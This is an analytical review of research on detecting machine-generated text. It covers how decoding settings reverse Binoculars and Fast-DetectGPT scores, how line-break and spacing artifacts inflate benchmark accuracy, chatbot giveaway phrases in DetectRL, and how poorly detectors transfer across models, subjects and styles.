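If one model does both jobs, the numerator is the expected surprisal minus the actual surprisal. In the first row of the table, the expected total over ten positions is 12.96 and the actual total is 10.71. Dividing the difference of 2.26 by the standard deviation of 2.11 gives 1.1.

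Both scores therefore depend on machines picking more probable words than people do. Bao and colleagues tested their score with other decoders, but tried only top-k sampling with k = 40, top-p sampling with p = 0.96 and a temperature of 0.8. All three favour probable words, so the test didn't cover generators that favour improbable ones.

### From 0.99 to 0.002

Dubois and colleagues gave both scores favourable conditions by using the generator itself, Llama-3.2-3B, as one scoring model and its instruction-tuned version as the other. The table shows some of the AUROCs and the average perplexity of the generated texts. Human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

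| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Repetition penalty 1.20 | 547 | 0.016 | 0.477 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 74 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
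| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Eta, 0.0001 | 17.4 | 0.767 | 0.780 |

At a temperature of 1.3, Binoculars separates the two classes almost perfectly but in reverse order, rating the human text as more machine-like in 998 of every 1,000 pairs. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold could fix this by flagging texts with very high scores as well as very low ones. An AUROC near 0.5 is usually a more serious problem. With a repetition penalty of 1.05, for example, the Fast-DetectGPT scores of human and machine texts overlap almost completely, so no threshold would help.

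A second threshold would make the detector flag some human writing with very high surprisal, such as experimental poetry or lists of part numbers. It also would not catch generated text whose surprisal is about the same as that of human writing. Binoculars' AUROC falls from 0.945 at a temperature of 0.9 to 0.020 at 1.1, so it must pass through 0.5 at some temperature in between, and a user could look for that setting.

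The most extreme results matter less in practice than they seem to, because the generated text is useless. In one sample at a temperature of 1.2, a research abstract starts more or less normally and then turns into word fragments and bits of code. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.006 at this setting, so it almost always rated the generated text as more human than real human writing.

The repetition penalty of 1.05 is a more serious problem. The sample at that setting is readable, although it contains the invented word "constraintigraph" and a strange reference to Petri nets. Dubois and colleagues collected no human ratings, so these judgements rest on one sample per setting, all from the same prompt. At the settings with the most human-like vocabulary, Binoculars lost accuracy without reversing, scoring 0.92 at k = 100 and 0.77 with the weakest eta setting.

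They tried to fix both scores by replacing the main scoring model with an equal mixture of all 37 decoders' probabilities. Most AUROCs improved slightly, but with the penalty of 1.05, Binoculars' AUROC rose only from 0.071 to 0.099. A third detector, DNA-GPT, has a model rewrite the text and counts the word sequences that the two versions share. It did well only on highly repetitive output. Its AUROC was 0.94 at p = 0.3 but 0.49 at a temperature of 0.9.

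### Why the scores fail

To find the cause, Dubois and colleagues measured several properties of the text at each setting and correlated them with the AUROCs. Pearson correlations measure how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship. Rank correlations measure only how consistently one goes up when the other does.

| Property | Binoculars, Pearson | Binoculars, rank | Fast-DetectGPT, Pearson | Fast-DetectGPT, rank |
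|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the text | −0.46 | −0.94 | −0.61 | −0.94 |
| Entropy of the main model's predictions | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| Divergence between the two scoring models | −0.85 | −0.91 | −0.90 | −0.92 |
| Distance between the decoder's and the model's probabilities | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Ease of detection depends on whether a decoder changes the model's own probabilities to favour probable words or improbable ones. The size of the change hardly matters, since heavy truncation, in the last row, changes the probabilities a great deal and is very easy to detect.

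Dubois and colleagues attribute the failures to entropy and to the divergence between the two scoring models. On strange text, the main model's predictions of what comes next become less certain and diverge from the other model's, which supposedly makes the detectors more likely to label the text as human. Dubois and colleagues consider perplexity less important because its Pearson correlation is much weaker, and they take this as evidence that dividing by the expected surprisal works as Hans and colleagues intended.

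The rank correlations in the paper's appendix weaken that argument. By rank, perplexity predicts failure about as well as the other two properties. Its Pearson correlation is low because a straight line fits poorly when perplexity ranges from under 3 to over 14,000 and AUROC can't go below 0.

Divergence between the two models is also a doubtful explanation for the reversal. When the models disagree more, the expected surprisal in the denominator of the Binoculars ratio rises, other things being equal, which lowers the score and makes the text look more machine-generated. In the ten-position example, using q for both models removes all disagreement, yet the third text still scores 1.55. Disagreement is therefore more likely a side effect of strange text than the cause of the reversal. The simpler explanation is that these generators produce words even less probable than the model predicts.

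Simpson's index, a very crude measure of repetition, supports this. It is the chance that two words drawn at random from a text are the same, so it can be computed without a language model. Its correlation with the AUROC of Binoculars was 0.97. Binoculars worked only where the generator repeated itself. However, all of these correlations come from neighbouring settings of a single model, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent cases would be.

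### The same pattern in RAID

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, had already found the main weakness with fewer settings and more models. RAID has 11 generators and four decoding strategies: greedy decoding and untruncated sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2, which is available only for the open models. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of machine texts each detector flagged at that threshold from three open models without chat tuning: GPT-2, Mistral and MPT.

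| Detector | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | Untruncated | Untruncated with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.8% | 56.1% | 79.7% | 0.6% |
| GLTR | 99.6% | 56.9% | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector (large) | 98.5% | 43.0% | 67.2% | 53.4% |

The three probability scores flagged under 1% of the machine texts in the last column and 5% of the human texts, so they were about eight times as likely to flag a human text as a machine one. This matches the reversal in the 2025 study, even though Binoculars used a different pair of scoring models here, neither of which had generated any of the texts. The RoBERTa detector, which was trained on text from several decoders, caught about half of the machine texts in that column.

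Keskar and colleagues recommended combining greedy decoding with a penalty. This combination harmed detection much less than the penalty with untruncated sampling did. That would be expected if the texts detectors miss are those full of improbable words, since a greedy decoder still takes the best remaining option at each step.

RAID also includes chat models, whereas the 2025 study tested only Llama-3.2-3B, a base model. On the chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral and MPT, Binoculars caught 99.7% of untruncated text and 60.6% when the penalty was added. Chat tuning makes a model more certain of its next word, so even untruncated sampling seldom picks an unlikely one. The sharp fall just above a temperature of 1 may therefore be much gentler, or start at a higher temperature, for the chat models that most people use.

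Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small generator, and only in English. They also varied one decoding method at a time, although a standard sampler lets users combine them. A high temperature with nucleus sampling could remove much of the nonsense while keeping surprisal close to that of human text, but none of the 37 settings combines the two.

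## Line breaks as a giveaway: the 2026 audit of scientific benchmarks

The decoding experiments traced detectors' successes and failures to the words a generator picks, but a dataset's formatting can also reveal which texts are machine-generated. In an October 2026 preprint, Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for such cues in benchmarks of scientific writing. They were suspicious because benchmark scores had come close to 100% while language models kept improving, which should have made detection harder. The developers of one benchmark, GPABench2, reported over 99.9% accuracy on abstracts written entirely by GPT.

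Voznyuk works for Advacheck, an Estonian company that sells plagiarism detection and also flags AI-written passages. Both researchers were on the company's team in a 2025 detection contest, which Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues describe in *Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1*. They now audit the contest's data, which they know well from competing, but they also have a commercial interest in the subject. Anyone can check the main finding by counting spaces in public datasets.

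### A classifier that ignores the words

The audit covers ten sets of scientific documents from six sources. Six of the ten descend from M4, a collection that Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) built by asking several language models to write, for example, an abstract for a given paper title. Two later competitions, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, reused and extended M4's data. The other four sets come from GPABench2 (computer science and physics), CHEAT (abstracts) and IDMGSP (introductions to papers).

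Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on each set, using 27 features that don't depend on which words a text contains. The features include average word and sentence length, the share of distinct words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and capital letters. Four formatting features measure the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes.

They then normalized the texts by replacing every line break or run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. In the table, the second and third columns give macro-F1 for all 27 features before and after normalization. The fourth gives the AUC of the four formatting features alone, and the last gives the score of a classifier based on word counts.

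| Dataset | 27 features | Normalized | Formatting only | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
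| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the three arXiv sets, formatting alone is nearly enough to tell human from machine text, and normalizing it lowers the classifier's score by 0.20 to 0.27. On the other sets, the drop is at most 0.027. Human and machine texts in the peer reviews and IDMGSP also differ in formatting, but the other features separate them almost as well without it. In M4's peer reviews, for example, the typical human text is about twice as long as the typical machine text.

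Formatting barely distinguishes human abstracts from machine-generated ones in GPABench2 and CHEAT, but a classifier using word counts separates them almost perfectly. The two groups differ in average word length, which cleaning up the formatting cannot change. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore treat this difference as one of style rather than a pipeline artifact.

They also compare the 27-feature classifier, which they call the probe, with the winners of the two competitions, who scored 0.975 (accuracy) at SemEval and 0.831 (macro-F1) at COLING. The comparison favors the probe because its training and test texts came from the same set, while the competitions covered several kinds of writing.

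### Where the line breaks came from

The human abstracts in the arXiv sets have a median line length of 76 characters, which fits the old convention of wrapping text at 80 columns. The machine abstracts have a median of about 480 characters per line. A 1,200-character abstract would therefore take about 16 lines if a person wrote it and two or three if a machine did.

Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval sets also contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. A rule that labels a text "human" if it has a double space correctly classifies all the human texts and 98% of the machine texts, or 99% overall. Authors differ in whether they type one space or two after a full stop, so a rate of 100% suggests that software added the spaces.

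The audit's abstract attributes the line breaks to PDF extraction. But Wang and colleagues took their human abstracts from an arXiv corpus on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, so the breaks were probably already in that corpus. They had warned that simple artifacts in the machine texts, such as repeated line breaks, could keep a detector from learning more general signals, but here the human texts had the more regular pattern.

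The COLING-2025 organizers removed the double-space cue. Double spaces now occur in 4% of the human abstracts and 7% of the machine ones, so they no longer help detectors tell the two apart. Line breaks still occur in 91% of the human abstracts and 26% of the machine ones. IDMGSP has the opposite pattern, with line breaks in 24% of the machine introductions and none of the human ones.

Some evidence that detectors use such cues predates the audit. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each token, to a RoBERTa detector trained on arXiv text. Punctuation marks and whitespace were among the most important features.

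### Re-wrapping a text without changing a word

A cue in the data doesn't prove that a particular detector uses it. To find out, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of each text without changing the words. For each dataset, they measured the typical line lengths, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes separately for human and machine texts. They could then give any document either kind of formatting. A program checked that each edited text had the same letters and digits, in the same order, as the original.

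Human formatting on a machine text is the real test. Machine formatting on the same text is the placebo, since it is an edit of the same kind that doesn't make the text look more human. Let T be the machine texts that the detector labelled correctly before any edit. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is then:

ARS = share of T labelled "human" after human formatting

placebo = share of T labelled "human" after machine formatting

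net ARS = ARS − placebo

On M4's arXiv set, for example, one detector correctly flagged 183 of 500 machine abstracts. Its net score was 0.579, so human formatting reversed about 106 more of those decisions than machine formatting did.

The score has a selection problem. A weak detector may catch mostly the texts whose formatting looks most machine-like, and human formatting changes these the most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, which covers all the machine texts and needs no threshold. They take the average fall in the detector's machine score after human formatting and subtract the average fall after machine formatting. The original score cancels out, which leaves:

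net drop = average of (score with machine formatting − score with human formatting)

### Three public detectors

The audit applied both measures to three detectors that anyone can download, none of which had trained on these benchmarks. The HC3 detector is a RoBERTa network released with a collection of questions answered by human experts and by ChatGPT. The GPT-2 detector is the base-size version of the one OpenAI released in 2019. RADAR was trained against a model that paraphrases text to evade it.

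In the table, "caught" is the share of machine texts the detector flagged before any edit, "reversed" is the net ARS, and "drop" is the net drop in score.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught | Reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | SemEval-2024, arXiv | 32% | 45% | 0.200 |
| HC3 | M4, arXiv | 37% | 58% | 0.267 |
| HC3 | COLING-2025, arXiv | 44% | 42% | 0.207 |
| GPT-2 | SemEval-2024, arXiv | 42% | 34% | 0.137 |
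| GPT-2 | M4, arXiv | 51% | 23% | 0.121 |
| GPT-2 | COLING-2025, arXiv | 38% | 35% | 0.138 |
| RADAR | SemEval-2024, arXiv | 23% | 18% | −0.006 |
| RADAR | M4, arXiv | 33% | 5% | −0.019 |
| RADAR | COLING-2025, arXiv | 26% | 12% | 0.013 |

According to the preprint's abstract, re-wrapping reverses 20 to 27% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, but the results section gives the share as 42 to 58%. The results section also gives 0.20 to 0.27 as the average drop in the machine score, which the abstract seems to have presented as a share of decisions. The reversals amount to 14 to 21% of all machine-generated abstracts, including those the detector had already missed.

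Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that RADAR doesn't rely on formatting at all, but it would be safer to say that it relies on formatting much less than the other two detectors. Its average score hardly changed, but it had little room to fall because RADAR caught only a quarter to a third of the arXiv texts to begin with. RADAR also lost 5 to 18% of its few correct decisions.

Giving machine formatting to human texts that a detector had labelled correctly changed at most 2% of the decisions. Line breaks help a machine text pass as human, but removing them from a human text seldom makes a detector label it as machine-generated. This one-sided effect fits the result of Bakhtin and colleagues, whose detector tended to classify anything unlike its own generator's output as human.

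### A control with the cue reversed

IDMGSP is a useful control because its machine texts are the ones with line breaks. If a detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, the placebo (machine formatting) should reverse more decisions there than the real test (human formatting). With the HC3 detector, machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the correct decisions and human formatting reversed 7.9%, for a net ARS of −0.339. The drop over all machine texts was also negative, at −0.171, with a confidence interval from −0.206 to −0.138.

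Selection can't easily explain this, since it should make the results more positive. On CHEAT, where the two classes have the same formatting, the drop was −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. Together, these results are good evidence that the HC3 detector responds to the line breaks themselves.

The size of the reversal is harder to interpret. Only 24% of IDMGSP's machine introductions contain a line break, yet "machine formatting" reversed 41.8% of the decisions. This may be because the program draws line lengths from all the machine texts together. A few texts with many short lines would then supply most of the lengths, and the edited texts would have more breaks than a typical machine introduction. The GPT-2 detector didn't show the reversal (−0.005), although it had been sensitive to formatting on the arXiv sets.

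### Why RoBERTa sees line breaks and DeBERTa doesn't

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also fine-tuned two networks, RoBERTa and the later, similar DeBERTa-v3, on the benchmarks themselves, whereas the public detectors had been trained on other data. RoBERTa converts text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which keeps line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa-v3 uses SentencePiece, which drops line breaks and reduces a run of spaces to one, so an abstract produces the same tokens whether or not its lines are wrapped.

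These are the macro-F1 scores for networks trained and tested on the same arXiv set:

| Dataset | 27-feature probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa matched or outperformed the probe on these sets, so the claim in the audit's abstract that the probe outperformed every detector is wrong. The probe did outperform the three baselines in the main comparison, DeBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, the best of which scored 0.868.

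DeBERTa's scores are close to the probe's on normalized text, 0.73 to 0.75, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the gap between the two networks to the tokenizer. The tokenizer can explain why DeBERTa lacks the line-break cue, but not why it did so badly without it. A word-count classifier, which also ignores line breaks, scored 0.880 on the SemEval set, and DeBERTa should have been able to learn at least as much from the words. DeBERTa's average over all ten sets also differs between two of the preprint's tables, 0.79 in one and 0.88 in the other, for the same kind of split.

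In an older study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. It correctly labelled all 100 abstracts in a small test, while human raters averaged 72%. Line breaks probably can't account for that score, because XLM-R also uses SentencePiece. ChatGPT was the only generator in that test, which makes the task easier, but DeBERTa's results may still reflect its training as much as line breaks. Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might do better.

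If two teams test detectors on raw arXiv text, the team whose tokenizer keeps line breaks has an advantage unrelated to how well its detector analyzes the writing itself.

### Training on normalized text

A detector that relies on line breaks should fail on documents without them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the arXiv-trained networks on four sets they call format-clean. RoBERTa scored 0.333 on each, the macro-F1 of a detector that gives every text the same label. When they normalized the text before training, the average rose to 0.652. The gain depended on the training set:

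| Trained on arXiv abstracts from | Raw text | Normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| COLING-2025 | 0.333 | 0.744 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.333 | 0.680 |
| M4 | 0.333 | 0.530 |

This is the audit's strongest evidence that formatting can prevent a network from learning anything more useful. The normalized detectors were still mediocre, though. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the one trained on M4 had learned hardly anything that carried over. The fourth format-clean set also seems to be IDMGSP, the only remaining one outside the M4 family, where the formatting features had an AUC of 0.785.

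The benefit was much smaller across all ten sets. RoBERTa's average score on the set it was trained on fell from 0.981 to 0.907, while its average on the other sets rose from 0.662 to 0.692. The preprint describes this as a reduction of the generalization gap by a third, from 0.320 to 0.216. About 70% of that reduction comes from the lower score on familiar data, and the remaining 0.030 comes from better transfer. DeBERTa's scores hardly changed, as expected, because its input never included the line breaks.

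Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried to keep the raw text and give less weight to the easy examples. If the 27-feature classifier assigns probability p to a text's correct label, the text gets a weight proportional to:

weight = 1 − p

On the arXiv sets, p was about 0.99 for almost every text, which left the networks little to learn from. On the SemEval set, both networks gave every text the same label. Over all ten sets, RoBERTa's average fell to 0.836 on familiar data and 0.657 on unfamiliar data, worse than with normalization alone. The method helped slightly on GPABench2 and IDMGSP, where the simple features left more examples undecided.

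### What the probe predicts

The probe takes little computing to run, and its score could serve as a warning because it predicted how strongly the HC3 detector responded to formatting. Across the ten sets, the rank correlation between the probe's macro-F1 and the detector's net ARS was 0.94. For the four formatting features alone, it was 0.77.

This result follows partly from the test's design. When human and machine texts have the same formatting, the real edit and the placebo are nearly the same, so the net score has to be close to zero. Six of the ten sets also share an origin, so the sets are not all independent.

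The probe, the formatting features and the net ARS all failed to predict which training sets would produce detectors that transfer badly. Their correlations with the generalization gap were −0.16, −0.24 and −0.33, respectively. None differs significantly from zero, and all three are negative, when one would expect them to be positive. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that how easily a benchmark can be gamed and how badly its detectors transfer are separate properties.

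This is consistent with the collapse to 0.333 because the gap is measured against the average of the other nine sets. For a detector trained on arXiv abstracts, two of those nine have similar line breaks. The shortcut still works on them, which raises the average and partly hides the failure elsewhere. A detector can also transfer badly for reasons unrelated to formatting, such as dependence on one model's vocabulary. A low probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark produces good detectors.

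### Opening phrases and refusals in DetectRL

Pipeline artifacts can also consist of words. *DetectRL* (2024) is a benchmark meant to be more realistic than earlier ones, with texts paraphrased, polished or altered to evade detection. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found that many of its machine texts still contained the chatbot's remarks to the user. Some began with phrases such as "Here is", and others were refusals to do the task.

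They searched the 56,000 machine texts for a list of such patterns. The counts include some false alarms, because a few patterns match ordinary words such as "abstract".

| Model | Texts with a giveaway | Share | Opening phrases | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 98.5% | 13,261 | 448 |
| PaLM | 4,252 | 30.4% | 1,585 | 1,703 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,990 | 14.2% | 1,352 | 27 |
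| ChatGPT | 287 | 2.1% | 8 | 6 |

Dingfelder and Riess trained a RoBERTa detector on the Claude texts, and it was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test data. When they put the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts, the detector labelled only 68 (12.1%) as human. This error is the reverse of the one in the audit, where adding line breaks let machine texts pass as human.

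To clean the data, the researchers removed the refusals and deleted the sentences that contained the other patterns. They used GPT-4.1 mini to repair texts from which the program had cut too much or too little. A detector trained on the cleaned texts correctly labelled 544 of the 560 prefixed human texts (97.1%).

Cleaning didn't improve transfer. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on the original Claude abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other subjects and other models. On cleaned test data, the AUROC was 0.878 for the first and 0.854 for the second. The first detector must therefore have learned features besides the opening phrases, even though nearly every machine text it trained on had such a giveaway. RoBERTa, by contrast, seems to have learned only the line breaks. However, the other test texts come from the same benchmark, so they may share further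 cues. Dingfelder and Riess didn't rerun DetectRL's full set of tests, so it is still unknown how much the giveaways inflate published results on the benchmark.

### How common the problem is

Formatting cues are sometimes weaker. Dugan and colleagues noticed numbered lists in RAID's machine-written recipes and regular line breaks in other texts, but estimated that these cues had little effect on detection. However, *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024), an earlier survey that Voznyuk and Grabovoy worked on, found that every dataset it analysed failed at least one quality check.

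Short posts can have the same problem as scientific abstracts. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) paired real social media posts about disasters with posts that a language model wrote from the same facts. A classifier given seven surface features of each post, but not its text, reached an AUROC of 0.784. A detector trained on the posts reached 0.733, but this fell to 0.594 after Zhou and Zhan evened out surface differences such as retweet markers and hashtags.

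Some dataset builders now clean their texts, but not always both the human and the machine ones. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) strips headings, bold markers and extra line breaks from several kinds of machine text to match the human texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes removing repeated spaces and normalizing punctuation in the human texts. Cleaning only one class can reverse a cue instead of removing it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend giving both classes the same formatting before release and publishing the probe's score with the data.

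A detector can also normalize each text when checking it. *MELD* (2026) tested four detectors on human-written arXiv texts in eight formats, including plain text, headings, lists and tables. With normalization on, the detectors wrongly flagged at most 1% of the texts in any format.

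## Recent detectors on unfamiliar models, subjects and writing styles

Training on many decoders and normalizing formatting remove two known causes of failure, but a detector may still depend on the models and kinds of writing in its training data. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this by changing the model, subject or style.

### From ChatGPT to Mistral

*Detecting the Machine* compares detectors on two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs them with answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The team matched human and machine answers to within 20% in length so that detectors couldn't use length as a cue. The table gives AUROCs, with the training collection named first.

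| Detector | HC3, tested on HC3 | HC3, tested on ELI5 | ELI5, tested on ELI5 | ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Small convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost), 60+ style features | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Decision trees (random forest), 22 style features | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

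RoBERTa and BERT still ranked most pairs correctly on ELI5, the unfamiliar collection, but their thresholds were often wrong. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 97% on HC3 to 80% on ELI5. DeBERTa's fell from 89% to 57%, although its AUROC on ELI5 was still 0.88. DeBERTa gave Mistral's answers an average machine score of 0.9997, so nearly all its errors must have been on human answers, about 85% of which it flagged as machine-generated.

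The convolutional network and XGBoost made the opposite error. After training on HC3, they gave most human answers in ELI5 low scores but failed to detect about half of Mistral's answers.

Much of the difference between the collections is in the model that generated the text, since 69% of HC3's pairs come from the Reddit forum that also supplied ELI5. DeBERTa's false alarms are therefore puzzling, because the human writing should have been fairly familiar. A difference in how the two collections processed their human answers may partly explain them.

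The team also tried asking chat models whether a text was machine-generated, which requires no training set. Llama-2-13B had an AUROC of 0.81 on both HC3 and ELI5, much lower than a fine-tuned network on either. Adding labelled examples to the prompt lowered its AUROC to 0.67 on HC3 and 0.64 on ELI5. The benchmark also includes tests on five further open models, and the team concludes that no detector is reliable on new models and new subjects at the same time.

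### Tense, pronouns and passive voice

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth looked for features of the writing that could explain such failures. They collected 12,000 human texts, divided equally among abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven models write counterparts using six kinds of prompt. They removed headings, lists and phrases such as "Sure!" from the machine texts, and trained a separate detector for each of the 168 combinations of model, prompt and kind of text.

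The detectors were almost perfect on the combination of prompt, model and subject they had trained on. Most changes of prompt lowered accuracy only slightly, but it fell to between 80 and 89% when the change involved the prompt with three human examples. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Changing the subject lowered accuracy the most, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

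To explain these differences, the researchers measured 80 features, such as the share of past-tense verbs. For each feature f, they calculated:

gap(f) = average in human texts − average in machine texts

shift(f) = gap in the training data − gap in the test data

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 6% of the words in human texts and 4% in machine texts in the training data, but 5% and 6% in the test data. The gap is 2 percentage points in the training data and −1 in the test data, so the shift is 3 points. The researchers then correlated the shifts with accuracy across pairs of training and test sets.

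When only the generating model changed, DeBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with past tense (0.416) and RoBERTa's with the pronoun "it" (0.385). Squaring these values shows that past tense accounts for about 17% of the variation in DeBERTa's accuracy, and "it" for about 15% of the variation in RoBERTa's.

The method can miss important features because the shift can be positive or negative. In the example, swapping the training and test sets would change the shift from 3 to −3. If a mismatch harmed transfer equally in both directions, the correlation would be zero, however large the harm.

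Some narrower comparisons gave much higher correlations. For product reviews by Llama, the best feature had a correlation of 0.758 for RoBERTa across the six prompts. But each of these comparisons has only 36 pairs of training and test sets, so the best of 80 unrelated features would reach about 0.4 by chance. The 0.758 is well above that, but several other correlations in the same table are not.

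The researchers attribute the poor transfer from abstracts partly to passive voice, which is more common in abstracts. But no feature correlated significantly with transfer between subjects after they corrected for testing so many features. They acknowledge that correlations can't establish causes, and suggest that broader differences between the subjects are responsible.

### An F1 score of 0.97 that did not transfer

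Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used 38 features of style and structure with four standard classifiers. On data from the 2025 PAN contest, which covers essays, news and fiction, their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.9734 for machine text. Only one contest entry scored higher, at 0.989. On the COLING-2025 data, the same classifier scored 0.766, and another classifier's score fell from 0.969 to 0.672.

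Even a score of 0.766 does not show that a detector can recognise machine-generated text. About 63% of the texts in the COLING test are machine-generated, so labelling every text "machine" would score 0.77.

Detectors trained on COLING seem to transfer better, scoring 0.78 to 0.83 on PAN, but labelling every text "machine" would also score about 0.78. These detectors were already inaccurate on COLING itself, where the best of them wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%).

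Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. The variety of parts of speech mattered most for the PAN dataset, and the number of paragraphs for COLING. They infer that the detectors had learned patterns specific to each dataset rather than signs of machine authorship.

However, the program that made these measurements counts a new paragraph at every line break. The human texts that the COLING detector recognised had a median of 212 words and 17 "paragraphs", or roughly 12 words per paragraph, about the length of a line wrapped at 80 columns. The most important feature was therefore probably the familiar line-break artifact.

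The part-of-speech feature also seems to differ between datasets. It is supposed to be the entropy of the tags in a text, but its average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN and 12.0 in COLING. COLING texts average 260 words, and the entropy of a text that long can't exceed log₂ 260, or about 8, even if every word has a different tag. Unless the published values are wrong, the researchers must have computed the feature differently for the two datasets. A classifier that had learned to separate values near 2.3 from values near 2.2 would then have received values near 12 for both classes.

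One result suggests that style features can transfer. Averaging the probabilities of the four PAN classifiers gave an F1 score of 0.946 on Ghostbuster, a dataset of essays, news and creative writing that none of them was trained on. The best PAN classifier alone scored 0.64. The paper has no separate Ghostbuster scores for the other three, so it is hard to say why the average did so much better.

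### When a model imitates an author

A cue can also reverse when a model copies someone's style. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Each model then continued 30-token openings from the same author's books. In a second test, they gave four large models one to three posts by a blogger and had them continue another post in the same style.

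The table gives AUROCs for four scores that need no training on labelled texts. Lastde combines a text's likelihood with a measure of how token probabilities vary from one position to the next.

| Score | ChatGPT, ordinary text | Qwen2.5-72B, blogs | GPT-4o, blogs | Llama-3.1-8B, books | Qwen3-4B, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
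| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Excluding entropy, which usually ranks human and machine text in the wrong order even on ordinary text, the scores had AUROCs below 0.5 in 10 of 120 tests on ordinary text and 90 of 126 tests on books. The scores did not all fall below 0.5 on the same kinds of text. Lastde did so on GPT-4o's blog posts but not on most of the books.

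Gao and colleagues link the reversal to variety in wording, which they measure with RoBERTa. The network turns each token into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Repetitive text produces points that lie close to a surface with few dimensions, whereas varied text spreads out more. The measure estimates the number of dimensions the points fill. These are the averages for 150 human and 150 machine texts of each kind:

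| | Human | Machine | Machine minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News texts and machine continuations | 10.00 | 6.58 | −3.42 |
| Jane Austen and imitations by Phi-4 | 12.03 | 13.08 | +1.06 |

Suppose a detector labels a text "machine" if its value is below 8.3, halfway between the two news averages. It labels the average human and machine news texts correctly, but it labels both the average Austen passage and the average imitation "human". Raising the threshold to 12.6, halfway between the two Austen averages, gets both wrong, since the detector now labels Austen "machine" and the imitation "human". Only reversing the rule would correct these labels, and that would make the detector fail on news. Individual texts vary around these averages, so the example shows the direction of the errors but not their number.

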